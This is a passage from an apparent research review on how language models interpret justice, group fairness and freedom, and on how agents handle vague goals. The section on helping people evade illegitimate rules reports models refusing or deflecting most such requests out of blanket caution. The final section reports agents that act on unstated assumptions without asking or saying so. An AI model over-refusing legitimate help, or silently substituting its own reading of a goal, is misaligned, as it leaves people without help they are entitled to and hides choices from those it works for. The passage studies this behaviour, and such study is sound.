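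The form of the question also affected the answers. Han and colleagues asked some participants whether their share was acceptable and others whether they would like to swap with another pirate, and they counted a refusal to swap as a judgment that the share was fair. People judged shares fair 73 per cent of the time with the first question and 31 per cent with the second. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate hardly changed, from 30 to 26 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 25 to 46. Replacing "acceptable" with "fair" made the models stricter, though the effect was smaller for the advanced ones.

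Another model classified the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a smaller DeepSeek model and Phi-4 by the criterion they used, and a second classifier substantially agreed with it. When the models saw only their own share, they mostly checked whether it was proportional. When they were asked about a swap, they reasoned mainly about their own gain. When they were asked whether a share was acceptable and also knew how much the other pirates valued the shares, they mostly looked for envy. If a division was envy-free, the models reasoned about envy whatever the question. Otherwise, the criterion depended more on the question than on the division.

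When a swap would benefit both sides, every model took it more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas people took it less than half the time. Some people also accepted swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most models never did. This may reflect role-playing more than a view about fairness, since a prompt that casts the model as a pirate with treasure could encourage self-interested choices. However, changing the pirates to siblings or refugees made little systematic difference to the judgments of fairness.

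The study did not include equitability or maximin, so its results do not show whether these newer models still neglect equality. It did include the maximin share, a relaxed standard with a similar name, but that standard is based on what a person could guarantee herself by dividing the goods into piles and taking the worst one.

### Splitting money with a stranger

Researchers have also had models play the standard games of experimental economics. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, who has no say. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) puts the typical amount that people give at 20 to 30 per cent. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) uses a simple version in which the model starts with 100 points and its partner with none.

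If a model gave away half, it would be hard to tell which principle it followed. Equality and maximin both require an even split, and so does utilitarianism if each extra point is worth less to a player than the one before. If every point is worth the same, utilitarianism favors no particular split, because the total is always 100. The game therefore measures how much a player cares about someone else better than it distinguishes conceptions of justice. The amount a model gives is also unstable. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models divided sums of $5 to $15, and those that reasoned before answering gave more when the researchers induced sadness, as people do. The effect was weaker and less consistent in models that did not reason first.

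A punishment game can separate the principles better. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), one player divided $30 with another while a model watched. The model could then give up part of its own $10 reward to wipe out the first player's earnings. If the first player keeps $25 and gives $5, punishment leaves the first player with nothing and the second with $5. This narrows the gap between them from $20 to $5, but it also lowers the smaller payoff from $5 to nothing and destroys most of the money, so neither maximin nor utilitarianism supports it in a single round. DeepSeek-V3 often punished unequal divisions, while Qwen 2.5 rarely did. DeepSeek's behaviour fits a strong form of equality, but also the idea that people who treat others unfairly deserve to lose by it.

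### Behind a veil of ignorance

A veil of ignorance is another way to deal with self-interest. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) used one to test Rawls's prediction that people behind it would agree on maximin. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) report the full series of experiments, with students in Canada, the United States and Poland.

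In the basic design, five students learned about four principles and practised applying them to tables of household incomes. They then discussed which principle the group should adopt. If they agreed unanimously, the experimenters used that principle to select an income distribution, drew lots for each student's place in it, and paid each student real money in proportion to the income drawn. Here are the four distributions in one practice problem, with the principle that selects each.

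| Distribution | Poorest class | Richest class | Principle that selects it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $12,000 | $32,000 | Highest average |
| 2 | $13,000 | $28,000 | Highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $31,000 | Highest average with a floor of $13,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $21,000 | Maximin |

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about three in four chose the highest average with a guaranteed floor. Ten chose the highest average without a floor, and one chose maximin. Students said that nobody should starve, but that a floor set too high would weaken the incentive to work. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote, compared a floor to fire insurance. People will pay to rule out a calamity, but that doesn't commit them to improving the worst outcome regardless of what they give up.

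The agreement on a floor leaves its level open. In the practice problem, a floor of $15,000 selects the same distribution as maximin, while a floor of $12,000 or less selects the same one as maximizing the average. North American groups set floors averaging between about $10,300 and $11,300, which would have made no difference in that problem. But they chose without knowing which distributions their principle would apply to.

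Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* with groups of five language-model agents told to behave like college students. The agents discussed the principles in turns and voted in secret, and their payoffs were symbolic. The main run used three Gemini 2.5 models. Other runs used three Chinese models (from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba) or three other American models (from OpenAI and xAI).

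| Groups | Average with floor | Maximin | Highest average | Average with limited gap | No agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Other American models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini, in Spanish | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

Deck and colleagues conclude that the Gemini groups favoured the same principle as the students and disagreed less, but the second finding is doubtful. Frohlich and Oppenheimer report only seven failures to agree in all their experiments that required unanimity, all of them in Warsaw, where the organisers asked groups to vote after five minutes. These are probably the seven in this comparison. Every group that had as long as it wanted reached agreement.

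The difference between the Chinese and American models is more interesting, because maximin and a floor can lead to very different policies. But each row pools three models, so one unusual model could account for much of the gap, and the design doesn't show that country of origin is the cause. Language also mattered, as groups built on the Gemini models agreed on a floor in 30 of 34 runs in English and 27 of 34 in Mandarin, but in only half of the runs in Spanish.

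It is also unclear whose conception the agents expressed. A model told to act like a student may choose what it expects students to choose, and the original experiment is famous, so its result may be in the training text. The principle that combines a floor with a high average is also the obvious compromise on the list, and Neuman notes that post-training can reward compromise. Running the same groups without the student role and with unfamiliar names for the principles would help separate these explanations.

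### What small divisions leave out

Critics can fairly object that sharing a treasure is very different from running a tax system. Rawls's principle covers only the public system of law, so a model could consistently ignore maximin when handing out a bicycle and follow it when designing a welfare benefit. Also, nobody made or owned the treasure before the division, so no one can claim a larger share on grounds of entitlement or desert. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria ignore need, merit and past disadvantage, and they do not claim that their findings extend beyond four people and ten items.

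The objection is weaker for agents whose tasks are small divisions, such as dividing an estate's furniture among heirs. It matters much more in the surplus case, where one of the plans depends entirely on who paid the tax.

Experiments on people have used richer designs. In some of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's sessions, students earned money by correcting spelling mistakes, and the experimenters taxed and redistributed their earnings under the group's principle over three rounds. Deck and colleagues repeated the version in which chance assigned the incomes. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) describes another standard design, in which pairs of workers compete at a five-minute encryption task and a spectator with no stake decides how to divide their earnings. Sometimes the better performer wins and sometimes a coin toss decides, and in some cases redistribution has a cost.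 A model in the spectator's place would be following desert if it evened out winnings from a coin toss but not winnings from performance. The division of Ana's and Ben's goods cannot show whether a model follows desert in this way.

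## What models take fair and unbiased treatment of groups to mean

The division problems left out race, sex and religion, which make "fair" ambiguous in another way. Suppose the official chooses targeted aid, needs caseworkers to run it, and tells an agent to screen the job applicants fairly. The agent could ignore every applicant's group, or it could check whether some group is badly under-represented among caseworkers and try harder to recruit from it. People who disagree about which of these is right would each call their own choice unbiased.

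### Identical treatment and attention to differences

One view is that fairness means treating people identically whatever their group. Its usual technical form is fairness through unawareness. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) defines an algorithm as fair in this sense if it does not explicitly use protected attributes, such as race or sex, in its decisions. The moral case for this view is that each applicant has a claim to a decision based on her own record. The practical case is that anyone can test the rule by changing the name on an application and seeing whether the decision changes, and that forbidding an agent to weigh group membership prevents it from doing so badly.

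Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, defend the opposing view that fairness sometimes requires treating groups differently. Some of their reasons are legal. The American military draft, for example, applies only to men. Other reasons concern harm, because calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more damage than calling a girl one. They also argue that ignoring past discrimination makes present gaps look like innate differences. They cite Rawls's second principle, though he did not intend it for single decisions such as whether to hire someone.

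Wang and colleagues accept that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination, and a defender of identical treatment can agree with them about what the draft law says. Their main disagreement is over whether past discrimination against a group gives its present members a claim that other applicants lack. Wang and colleagues note that American law has recently moved towards identical treatment, citing the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions.

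A language model cannot be strictly unaware of the groups people belong to; at most, it can act as if it were. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model's training text is full of information about groups, and that models can guess a writer's age, location and gender from ordinary posts.

### Scoring attention to differences

Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as bias. They also sorted benchmarks into those that test facts (descriptive), value judgements (normative) and associations (correlation). People who reject the value behind a normative question can also reject its "correct" answer. Correlation benchmarks, which may have a model complete "the woman worked as", do not specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should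 be.

Their own suite has 16,000 questions, 2,000 for each of eight scenarios. Four scenarios are descriptive: religious populations, representation in occupations, American discrimination law and asylum claims. The other four are normative: harmful assumptions, harmful phrases, efforts to recruit under-represented groups and cultural appropriation. In each scenario, half the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them the same.

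One legal question concerns a shop that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. The model must say whether the shop could refuse to accommodate an interviewee who wears a baseball cap, one who wears a hijab, or either. The answer is the one with the cap, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. In a normative question, a man with a new briefcase and a man in a wheelchair enter a lawyer's office, and someone asks which of them could not understand the discussion. The model must say which assumption would be more harmful. The benchmark's answer is the assumption about the man in the wheelchair, because it repeats a stereotype. A model that finds both assumptions equally insulting gets no credit, even though it has made no factual mistake.

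The suite has two scores:

difference awareness = correct answers on the "different" questions ÷ all the "different" questions

contextual awareness = those correct answers ÷ (those correct answers + answers that single out a group on the "same" questions)

Random guessing scores one third on both measures. A model that singles out the right group in 100 of 1,000 "different" questions, and wrongly singles one out in 5 of the "same" questions, scores 0.10 on the first measure and 0.95 on the second. A model that always singles out a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second.

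### What a request for unbiased answers does

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The researchers then added instructions against bias to three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, and fell most on the normative questions. Some correct factual answers also became wrong. For example, an answer that women were over-represented in an occupation changed to one that neither sex was. Asylum was the exception, perhaps because a model told to avoid bias was more likely to grant one group's claim than to deny both.

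One of the four instructions is poor evidence of how models interpret "unbiased" by default, because it specified identical treatment: it described using protected characteristics as illegal and ruled out positive discrimination. The other three only called for answers that were unbiased, free of bias or free of stereotypes, and the scores fell with them too. So these models mostly took "unbiased" to mean "the same for every group", at least when that was one of the listed options.

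Wang and colleagues also tried instructions that explained why fairness can require different treatment. These raised difference awareness on the normative questions, but the models then singled out groups where they should not have. None of the instructions used "fair" without an explanation, so the experiment does not show how the models interpret the word on its own.

In the five models with an available base version, the tuned version scored better on both measures, so the comparison does not show that post-training pushes models towards identical treatment. Post-training could still have that effect, since developers who train models to do well on existing benchmarks would mostly reward identical treatment. Tuning may also have improved the models' ability to answer such questions at all, which would hide the effect.

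### Newer models

In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 250 questions from each scenario to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used 22 layouts that varied how the options were presented and whether the model answered before or after explaining itself. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across those layouts for five of the scenarios.

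| Scenario | GPT-5.5, difference | GPT-5.5, contextual | Claude Sonnet 4.6, difference | Claude Sonnet 4.6, contextual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination law | 0.75–0.79 | 0.77–0.89 | 0.81–0.86 | 0.64–0.73 |
| Harmful assumptions | 0.14–0.40 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.51–0.64 | 0.89–0.99 |
| Harmful phrases | 0.26–0.55 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.34–0.58 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Recruitment efforts | 0.70–0.88 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.76–0.97 | 0.62–0.72 |
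| Cultural appropriation | 0.47–0.61 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.68–0.85 | 0.78–0.95 |

Neither Claude nor GPT-5.5 interprets fair treatment the same way throughout. Both usually support extra effort to recruit an under-represented group into a well-paid occupation, and Claude supports it more often than GPT-5.5 when no group needs it according to the benchmark. On questions about harmful assumptions, GPT-5.5 sometimes scores below chance but hardly ever singles out a group wrongly, so it probably calls most pairs of assumptions equally harmful.

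Tang and colleagues stress the effect of layout, which explained about 90 per cent of the variation in difference awareness across repeated runs for a typical model and scenario. That share can be high even when scores barely change, as with GPT-5.5 on discrimination law. But scores on harmful assumptions vary enough that testing a single layout could give a misleading picture of the model. They varied only the layout, so it is still unclear whether asking newer models to be unbiased pushes them towards identical treatment.

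### Three measures that conflict

Researchers who compare outcomes between groups also have to choose what to make equal. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. Equalised odds requires selecting the same share of each group's suitable applicants, and the same share of its unsuitable ones. Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in each group. For example, 70 per cent of the people given a 70 per cent chance of doing well should do well, whichever group they belong to. For yes-or-no decisions, Anthis and colleagues treat calibration as equal precision, meaning that the same share of those selected from each group are suitable.

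Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to be caseworkers, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B would do the job well. The invented figures below show the agent's selection from group A and three possible selections from group B, each matching group A on one measure.

| Selection | Selected | Suitable among them | Share of suitable applicants selected | Share of unsuitable applicants selected | Precision |
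| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 50 | 40 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Group B, demographic parity | 50 | 18 | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Group B, equalised odds | 32 | 16 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Group B, equal precision | 20 | 16 | 80% | 5% | 80% |

The conflict would arise with other figures too. Let p be the share of a group that is suitable (its base rate), t the share of suitable applicants the agent selects, and f the share of unsuitable applicants it selects. The selection rate is then f + p(t − f). If t and f are the same for both groups but p differs, the selection rates are equal only when t = f, meaning that selection is unrelated to suitability. The ratio of suitable to unsuitable people among those selected, p/(1 − p) × t/f, also differs between the groups unless the agent never selects anyone unsuitable.

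To satisfy both demographic parity and equal precision, the agent would have to select 40 suitable people from group B, which has only 20. If the base rates were closer, it could satisfy both, but only by selecting a larger share of group B's suitable applicants than of group A's, which violates equalised odds. Anthis and colleagues cite proofs that real decisions cannot satisfy such combinations of criteria even approximately.

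Which measure seems fair depends partly on why 50 people in one group count as suitable and only 20 in the other. If the figures come from biased past appraisals, equalised odds and calibration will reproduce that bias. If they are accurate, demographic parity means hiring 32 people from group B who would do the job badly. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) favours equalised odds because demographic parity ignores base rates. Moving group B from one row of the table to another would generally mean giving it a different cut-off, which identical treatment forbids.

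### An agent told only to be fair

When the official tells the agent to screen applicants fairly, she leaves it to choose a definition of fairness. Anne Washington, quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), writes that there is "no single mathematical definition of fairness". The closest thing to a test of what an agent would choose is the system described in *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A user uploads a dataset, and a language model suggests which attributes are sensitive, which fairness metric to use and how to reduce the bias, all of which the user can accept or change.

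The metric the system suggests would be good evidence of a default conception, but Dai and colleagues do not report it. In their experiments, they fixed the metric in advance, as either demographic parity or equalised odds, and measured how well the system met it. They used five language models and two datasets, one on incomes and one on law students. In 19 of 20 comparisons, accuracy under the two metrics differed by no more than about three percentage points, so accuracy would seldom give an agent a strong reason to prefer one of them.

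Other experiments define fairness through how they score the results. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) includes a condition that simply tells a model to avoid biased reasoning, but scores its decisions on equalised odds and a weaker version of it. *FairCoder* (2025), which tests models on coding tasks, counts a model as fair if it refuses to use sensitive attributes or favours all groups equally. No published study appears to give an agent a dataset, tell it only to be fair, and then record which fairness measure its work satisfies.

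Without such a study, we can only guess. A coding agent might delete the column that records sex, since that takes one line of code. This would satisfy unawareness but not necessarily other definitions of fairness, because other columns can still indicate a person's sex. Anthis and colleagues describe couples who found that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands. The bank replied that it did not base decisions on gender.

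An agent might also choose whichever fairness measure it has the data to calculate. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) uses demographic parity mainly because that measure needs no data on true outcomes. A hiring agent is in a similar position because it never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,909 hiring, lending and medical triage decisions from four models, using profiles that were identical except for names suggesting different races and genders. An earlier draft reported substantial disparity because it compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. The highest and lowest of six random scores are on average about 2.25 times as far apart as two random scores, which accounted for nearly all of the effect.

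After the correction, 4 of 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt showed a consistent difference between groups, all in hiring. In each of the four, names suggesting white men scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. This could be a slight allowance for disadvantaged groups, but the design cannot establish that, because names also suggest social class and each group had only five names. In a further result, which fell just short of significance, names suggesting Black men scored lowest.

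The benchmark measures departures from identical treatment, so it cannot show what a model takes fairness to require. It also differs from a working agent's task, since the model makes each decision in a single reply and uses no tools. Morla and colleagues mention another study in which instructions against bias reduced disparities in simple hiring tests but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail. The effect of "unbiased" on multiple-choice answers may therefore be weaker, or absent, in an agent that reads full applications.

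### Why political lean predicts little here

Most of the models in the earlier tests leaned left, but left-leaning models do not always favour attention to group differences. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly do on recruitment efforts. The 2024 models, however, moved towards identical treatment when asked to be unbiased, and the defenders of that reading in the United States are often conservatives. GPT-5.5, which gave the most one-sidedly left-leaning answers in Schaul's test, also seldom treats an assumption that repeats a stereotype as worse than one that does not.

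A model could support a recruitment programme as policy and, without contradiction, take "unbiased" as an instruction to disregard groups, just as a person can vote for such a programme and mark exam papers without looking at the names. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which measured both a model's political lean and its reading of "unbiased". If it is right, the official could not predict from the model's left lean whether her agent will recruit harder from an under-represented group or delete the column that records group membership.

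## What models take freedom to mean

No published experiment appears to test whether models treat freedom as non-interference, self-mastery, non-domination or capability. Philosophers have applied these conceptions to AI, and Hamilton argues for the republican one, non-domination. The related experiments on models measure their attitudes to authority, their willingness to limit rights, whether they help people evade rules, and how varied their claims are about subjects such as free speech. Cases in which the conceptions of freedom conflict help us judge how much these results can show.

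### The servant, the traveller and the saver

A servant's master could lawfully forbid her to do anything, at any time and for any reason, but he is kind and never does.

A traveller wants to visit her sister in another city. No law or person stands in her way, but she cannot afford the trip.

A compulsory scheme puts 8 per cent of a saver's wages into a pension account. The scheme follows a published law, he can challenge its decisions in court, and it will make him better off over his lifetime.

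| Person | Negative liberty | Non-domination | Capability | Self-mastery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Servant | Free | Unfree | Free | Depends on whether she directs her own life |
| Traveller | Free | Free | Unfree | Depends on whether she directs her own life |
| Saver | Less free | Free | Free | Depends on what he has decided about saving |

Nobody interferes with the servant or the traveller, so only the saver loses negative liberty, even though the scheme benefits him. On the republican view, the servant is unfree because she depends on her master's goodwill. The saver is free on this view as long as the law controls the officials who run the scheme, but he would lose his freedom if one of them could freeze his account at will. On the capability view, the traveller is the one who lacks freedom, because she has no real opportunity to make the trip.

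The cases don't give enough detail to judge self-mastery. If the saver wants to save and keeps failing, the scheme helps him carry out his own decision, but if he has thought about it and would rather spend the money while he is young, the scheme overrides his decision. Berlin worried about rulers who ignore this difference and claim to know what people "really" want.

The verdicts in the table can be disputed. Philosophers who prefer non-interference to the republican view, such as Ian Carter, can reply that a master with so much power may well use it one day, and that this risk already reduces the servant's negative liberty. G. A. Cohen argued that poverty involves interference, since a guard will remove a passenger who has no ticket. An experimenter could address both objections by stating that the master will certainly never interfere, and by giving the traveller a broken-down car she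 cannot afford to repair.

A model whose default conception was non-domination would call the servant unfree and the other two free. It would answer the same way if the master were replaced by a landlord, the trip by a medical treatment and the pension by compulsory insurance. Its choices would also have to fit that conception. If an agent told to "promote freedom" could carry out only one measure, it would end the master's legal power if it held non-domination, pay for the repair if it held capability, and make the pension voluntary if it held negative liberty.

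Some answers would not indicate any of these defaults. A model that called all three people unfree might be combining several conceptions, or just responding to anything that sounds like a hardship. A model that listed the theories without choosing one would provide no evidence of its default until it had to act. The kindly master is a stock example in philosophy, so a model could repeat the republican answer from memory. Its answers about landlords and insurance would be better evidence.

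### Tests that define freedom in advance

Most chat models score in the "libertarian" half of the Political Compass, but this does not show which of these conceptions a model holds. The test's social statements mostly concern how much control the state, tradition or other authorities should have over people's lives. Someone who holds any of the four conceptions could agree that "all authority should be questioned".

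Disagreements about freedom in the market affect the economic axis. A person might reject "the freer the market, the freer the people" because workers without savings have to obey their employers. This is a republican objection about freedom, but it is scored as a move to the left, just as it would be if the person thought only that free markets produce too much inequality. A left-libertarian score is therefore compatible with several answers about the servant, the traveller and the saver.

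A more detailed definition can have the same effect. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MAVEN*, built a system for scoring news and social media posts on six values, one of which is freedom. They divide freedom into 12 indicators:

- thought, belief and speech
- academic and creative work
- personal liberty and privacy
- association, assembly and movement
- economic freedom and freedom of choice

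Under these definitions, freedom of movement is the right to choose a home, to travel and to enter or leave a country lawfully. The traveller has that right, so a news story about her would not count as reporting a violation. Her poverty would come under equity or justice, which are separate values in the system. A story about the saver could count against economic freedom, which includes property rights and freedom of contract. No indicator mentions dependence on another person's goodwill. The closest indicator, freedom of choice, concerns coercion by society or family, and the servant's master does not coerce her.

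The scoring rules enforce this list. An evaluator may give a post a nonzero freedom score only if at least one of the 12 indicators has a score with the same sign. A model that followed the rules would tend to produce the negative-liberty pattern even if its own default was non-domination. The system may be suitable for scoring media, but its results could not reveal a model's own conception of freedom.

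The definitions still leave room for judgement. Three models that scored the same posts gave the same overall freedom score to only 40 per cent of them, although they agreed on 85 per cent of the indicator scores. Many indicators are irrelevant to any given post, which probably inflates the second figure. Even so, some of the disagreement over the overall scores seems to come from how much weight each model gave a particular violation.

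### Which rights models will limit

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, come closer to testing for negative liberty. They wrote 144 scenarios in which a government limits one of 24 rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The limits were minor or severe and came in normal times, during civil unrest or after a natural disaster. Eleven models responded in eight languages, and another model rated their free-text answers from 1 (strongly rejecting the limit) to 5 (strongly endorsing it).

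All the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political rights. This might suggest that models put negative liberty first, since civil and political rights mostly protect people from interference, while economic and social rights mostly entitle them to resources.

The results for individual rights don't fit a negative conception of liberty well. Models limited property, freedom of movement and education most readily. The first two are in the civil and political group, and a defender of negative liberty would be unlikely to give them up first. The best-protected rights were freedom from torture, the presumption of innocence and recognition before the law. These shield people from arbitrary power, so a republican would protect them, but so would almost anyone else. The actor in every scenario is a government, so the experiment cannot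 show whether a model would classify someone as unfree because of a private master or a lack of money.

When Samway and colleagues told the models to act as a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority, the average scores in English under the two instructions differed by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B had one of the lowest scores without instructions (2.27), but it endorsed nearly every limit when told to defend government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction. Most models also accepted limits more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English.

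### Attitudes to authority

Psychologists measure authoritarianism by asking people whether they support punishing outsiders, obeying authorities and keeping to traditional norms. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) gave 17 models 15 such questionnaires, along with invented situations and realistic writing tasks. All the models agreed with a substantial share of the authoritarian statements in the questionnaires. In the writing tasks, such as drafting a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics, only about 1 to 8 per cent of responses were authoritarian.

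*The Ethics Engine* (2025) reports that GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Grok scored about half as high as typical people on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism. This is consistent with Einwiller and colleagues' result, because they compared models with someone who rejects every authoritarian statement, and many people don't reject them all.

Neither result shows which conception of freedom a model adopts. For example, one questionnaire item claims that the country needs law and order more than further civil rights, and a model could reject that claim on any of the four accounts.

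Models' multiple-choice scores had no correlation with their behaviour in the writing tasks (r = 0.01), while their free-text answers to the same statements had a correlation of 0.65. Both figures are uncertain because they come from only 14 models, but they give some reason to design tests of freedom in which models discuss the servant in their own words instead of choosing "free" or "unfree" from a list.

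### Helping people evade illegitimate rules

What models will help people do may be better evidence of how they understand freedom than the opinions they state. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tests whether models distinguish rules that deserve obedience from rules that do not. It uses 1,290 invented requests from people who want to evade a rule. In the control cases, the rule is just and properly applied. In the others, the authority is illegitimate, the rule is unjust or absurd, someone applies it unfairly, or the person has a good reason for an exception. The rules come from 19 kinds of authority, including national governments, landlords and housing associations.

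A model wrote the requests, and automatic checks removed those in which a reasonable person could defend the supposedly bad rule and those whose method, such as forgery, would give a separate reason to refuse. Pattison and colleagues then collected replies from 18 model configurations. Another model sorted the replies into those that helped, outright refusals, and deflections, which offer sympathy or alternatives but not what the person asked for.

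The models refused or deflected 75.4 per cent of the requests to evade bad rules and helped with the other 24.6 per cent. They helped with 4.2 per cent of the control requests, so whether a rule was just had some effect on their responses. Some requests called for information that could be dangerous in itself, but the models still declined 59.6 per cent of the rest.

The models differed widely. GPT-5.4 mini, without its reasoning mode, helped with 7.7 per cent of the requests about bad rules. Grok 4 helped with 58 per cent, but also with 33.5 per cent of the control requests, so much of its helpfulness came from being more permissive in general. The model used to classify the replies marked 57.5 per cent of those about bad rules as considering whether the rule deserved obedience. Human reviewers found that it applied this label too readily, so the true figure is probably lower.

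Republicans treat rule by someone who answers to nobody as the central case of unfreedom. The models helped most when the authority was illegitimate, in 32.9 per cent of cases, compared with 22.7 per cent when the person had a good reason for an exception. Non-domination would predict that order, but the difference is modest, and Pattison and colleagues suggest that models may simply recognise claims about legitimacy more easily.

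A refusal also doesn't show that the model thinks the person is free. A librarian might refuse to help a reader break a rule and still believe that the rule restricts the reader's freedom. Models may decline because their developers trained them to be cautious about any rule-breaking. The requests were all for help evading rules, so the results don't show how willingly a model would help someone complain or appeal. An agent told to promote tenants' freedom might refuse to help them get round a landlord's unlawful rule but agree to draft a complaint about it.

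Models may also value self-direction more when the person already has the authority to decide. On medical decisions, models in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) favoured autonomy when the patient was deciding, the patient's welfare when clinicians were, and collective justice when a committee was. If the same happened in politics, an agent's support for the saver's wishes could depend on whether he or the pension office made the request.

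### Democracy and the range of claims

Research on democracy has a limitation similar to that of the research on freedom. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 rated countries on indicators from V-Dem, a project that uses experts' judgements to measure democracy. The models' ratings were generally close to the experts'. For the countries on which experts disagreed most, however, one model consistently rated lower than the experts and the other almost always rated higher. One model may have applied a stricter standard of democracy than the other, or they may have had different beliefs about the countries. Since V-Dem supplied the indicators, the ratings do not show what either model would count as democratic if left to choose.

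Open-ended writing leaves more of that choice to the model. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, had 27 models write about 155 topics, including free speech and democracy, using 200 different prompts for each topic. Another model broke the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims. The researchers then grouped claims that implied each other, and calculated the diversity of each model's claims on a topic:

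diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of claims in each group. If a model makes four distinct claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If one claim accounts for 70 per cent and the other three for 10 per cent each, the model's diversity falls to about 2.6. Larger samples include more of the rare claims, so Wright and colleagues compared samples estimated to be equally complete.

Diversity has risen in recent generations of most model families, contrary to fears that it is stuck or falling. But every model was less diverse than the top 40 Google results, which averaged 3,110. GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621. Giving models search results to draw on increased their diversity. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones.

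These averages cover all the topics. Wright and colleagues give no separate score for free speech or democracy, but they show the most common claims about each across all the models. The top claims are broad, and the fifth most common appears about half as often as the first.

A general claim, such as "free speech is a basic right", fits every conception of freedom. A hundred claims about the dates of court cases would increase a model's diversity without adding another conception. Researchers would learn more about defaults by sorting the claims by the conception each one supports. Even then, a model can describe all the conceptions in an essay, whereas an agent that can carry out only one measure has to choose among the servant, the traveller and the saver.

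## What agents do with a goal nobody has defined

Suppose an official tells an agent to spend a surplus justly. The agent could ask what she means by "justly". It could state that it takes the word to mean helping the poorest, and then make the payments. Or it could make the payments and report that it has done as she asked, without mentioning that the word has other meanings. In the last two cases the agent acts on a conception she did not choose, but stating the assumption at least lets her see which one.

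Researchers have measured how often agents respond in each of these ways when a request lacks a detail. The requests concern research questions and software maintenance, not justice, so the results show how agents usually handle incomplete instructions in general.

### Research questions with details missing

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a long report. To learn what people leave out of their questions, they had three junior researchers ask such an agent their own questions for two weeks and revise any that got an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first had lacked. This was usually the scope (such as a period or place), an exact technical term, or a preference (such as the criteria for a good answer).

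Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from the questions in three existing benchmarks. Three agents answered the original and incomplete questions, and another model sorted the responses to the incomplete ones. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages across the benchmarks for questions missing all three kinds of information.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no recognition |
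| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18 | 8–33 | 55–74 |
| DR Tulu | 0–1 | 13–51 | 48–87 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2 | 6–18 | 80–93 |

An undefined "justly" is most like a missing preference, because the official has left out the criterion for a good result. When only preferences were missing, GPT-5.4 asked in at most 2.1 per cent of runs and the other two agents never did. Not asking may often have been sensible, since missing preferences lowered answer quality much less than a missing scope or term did. But some of those preferences concerned only the format of the report, whereas a missing conception of justice can change which plan the agent carries out.

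The agents' citations were no worse when questions were incomplete, but their well-supported answers tended to address a different question. One question was about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu's report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Likewise, an official who meant to ask about equality could receive a plan with accurate figures for every household and not notice that it answers a question about the worst-off instead.

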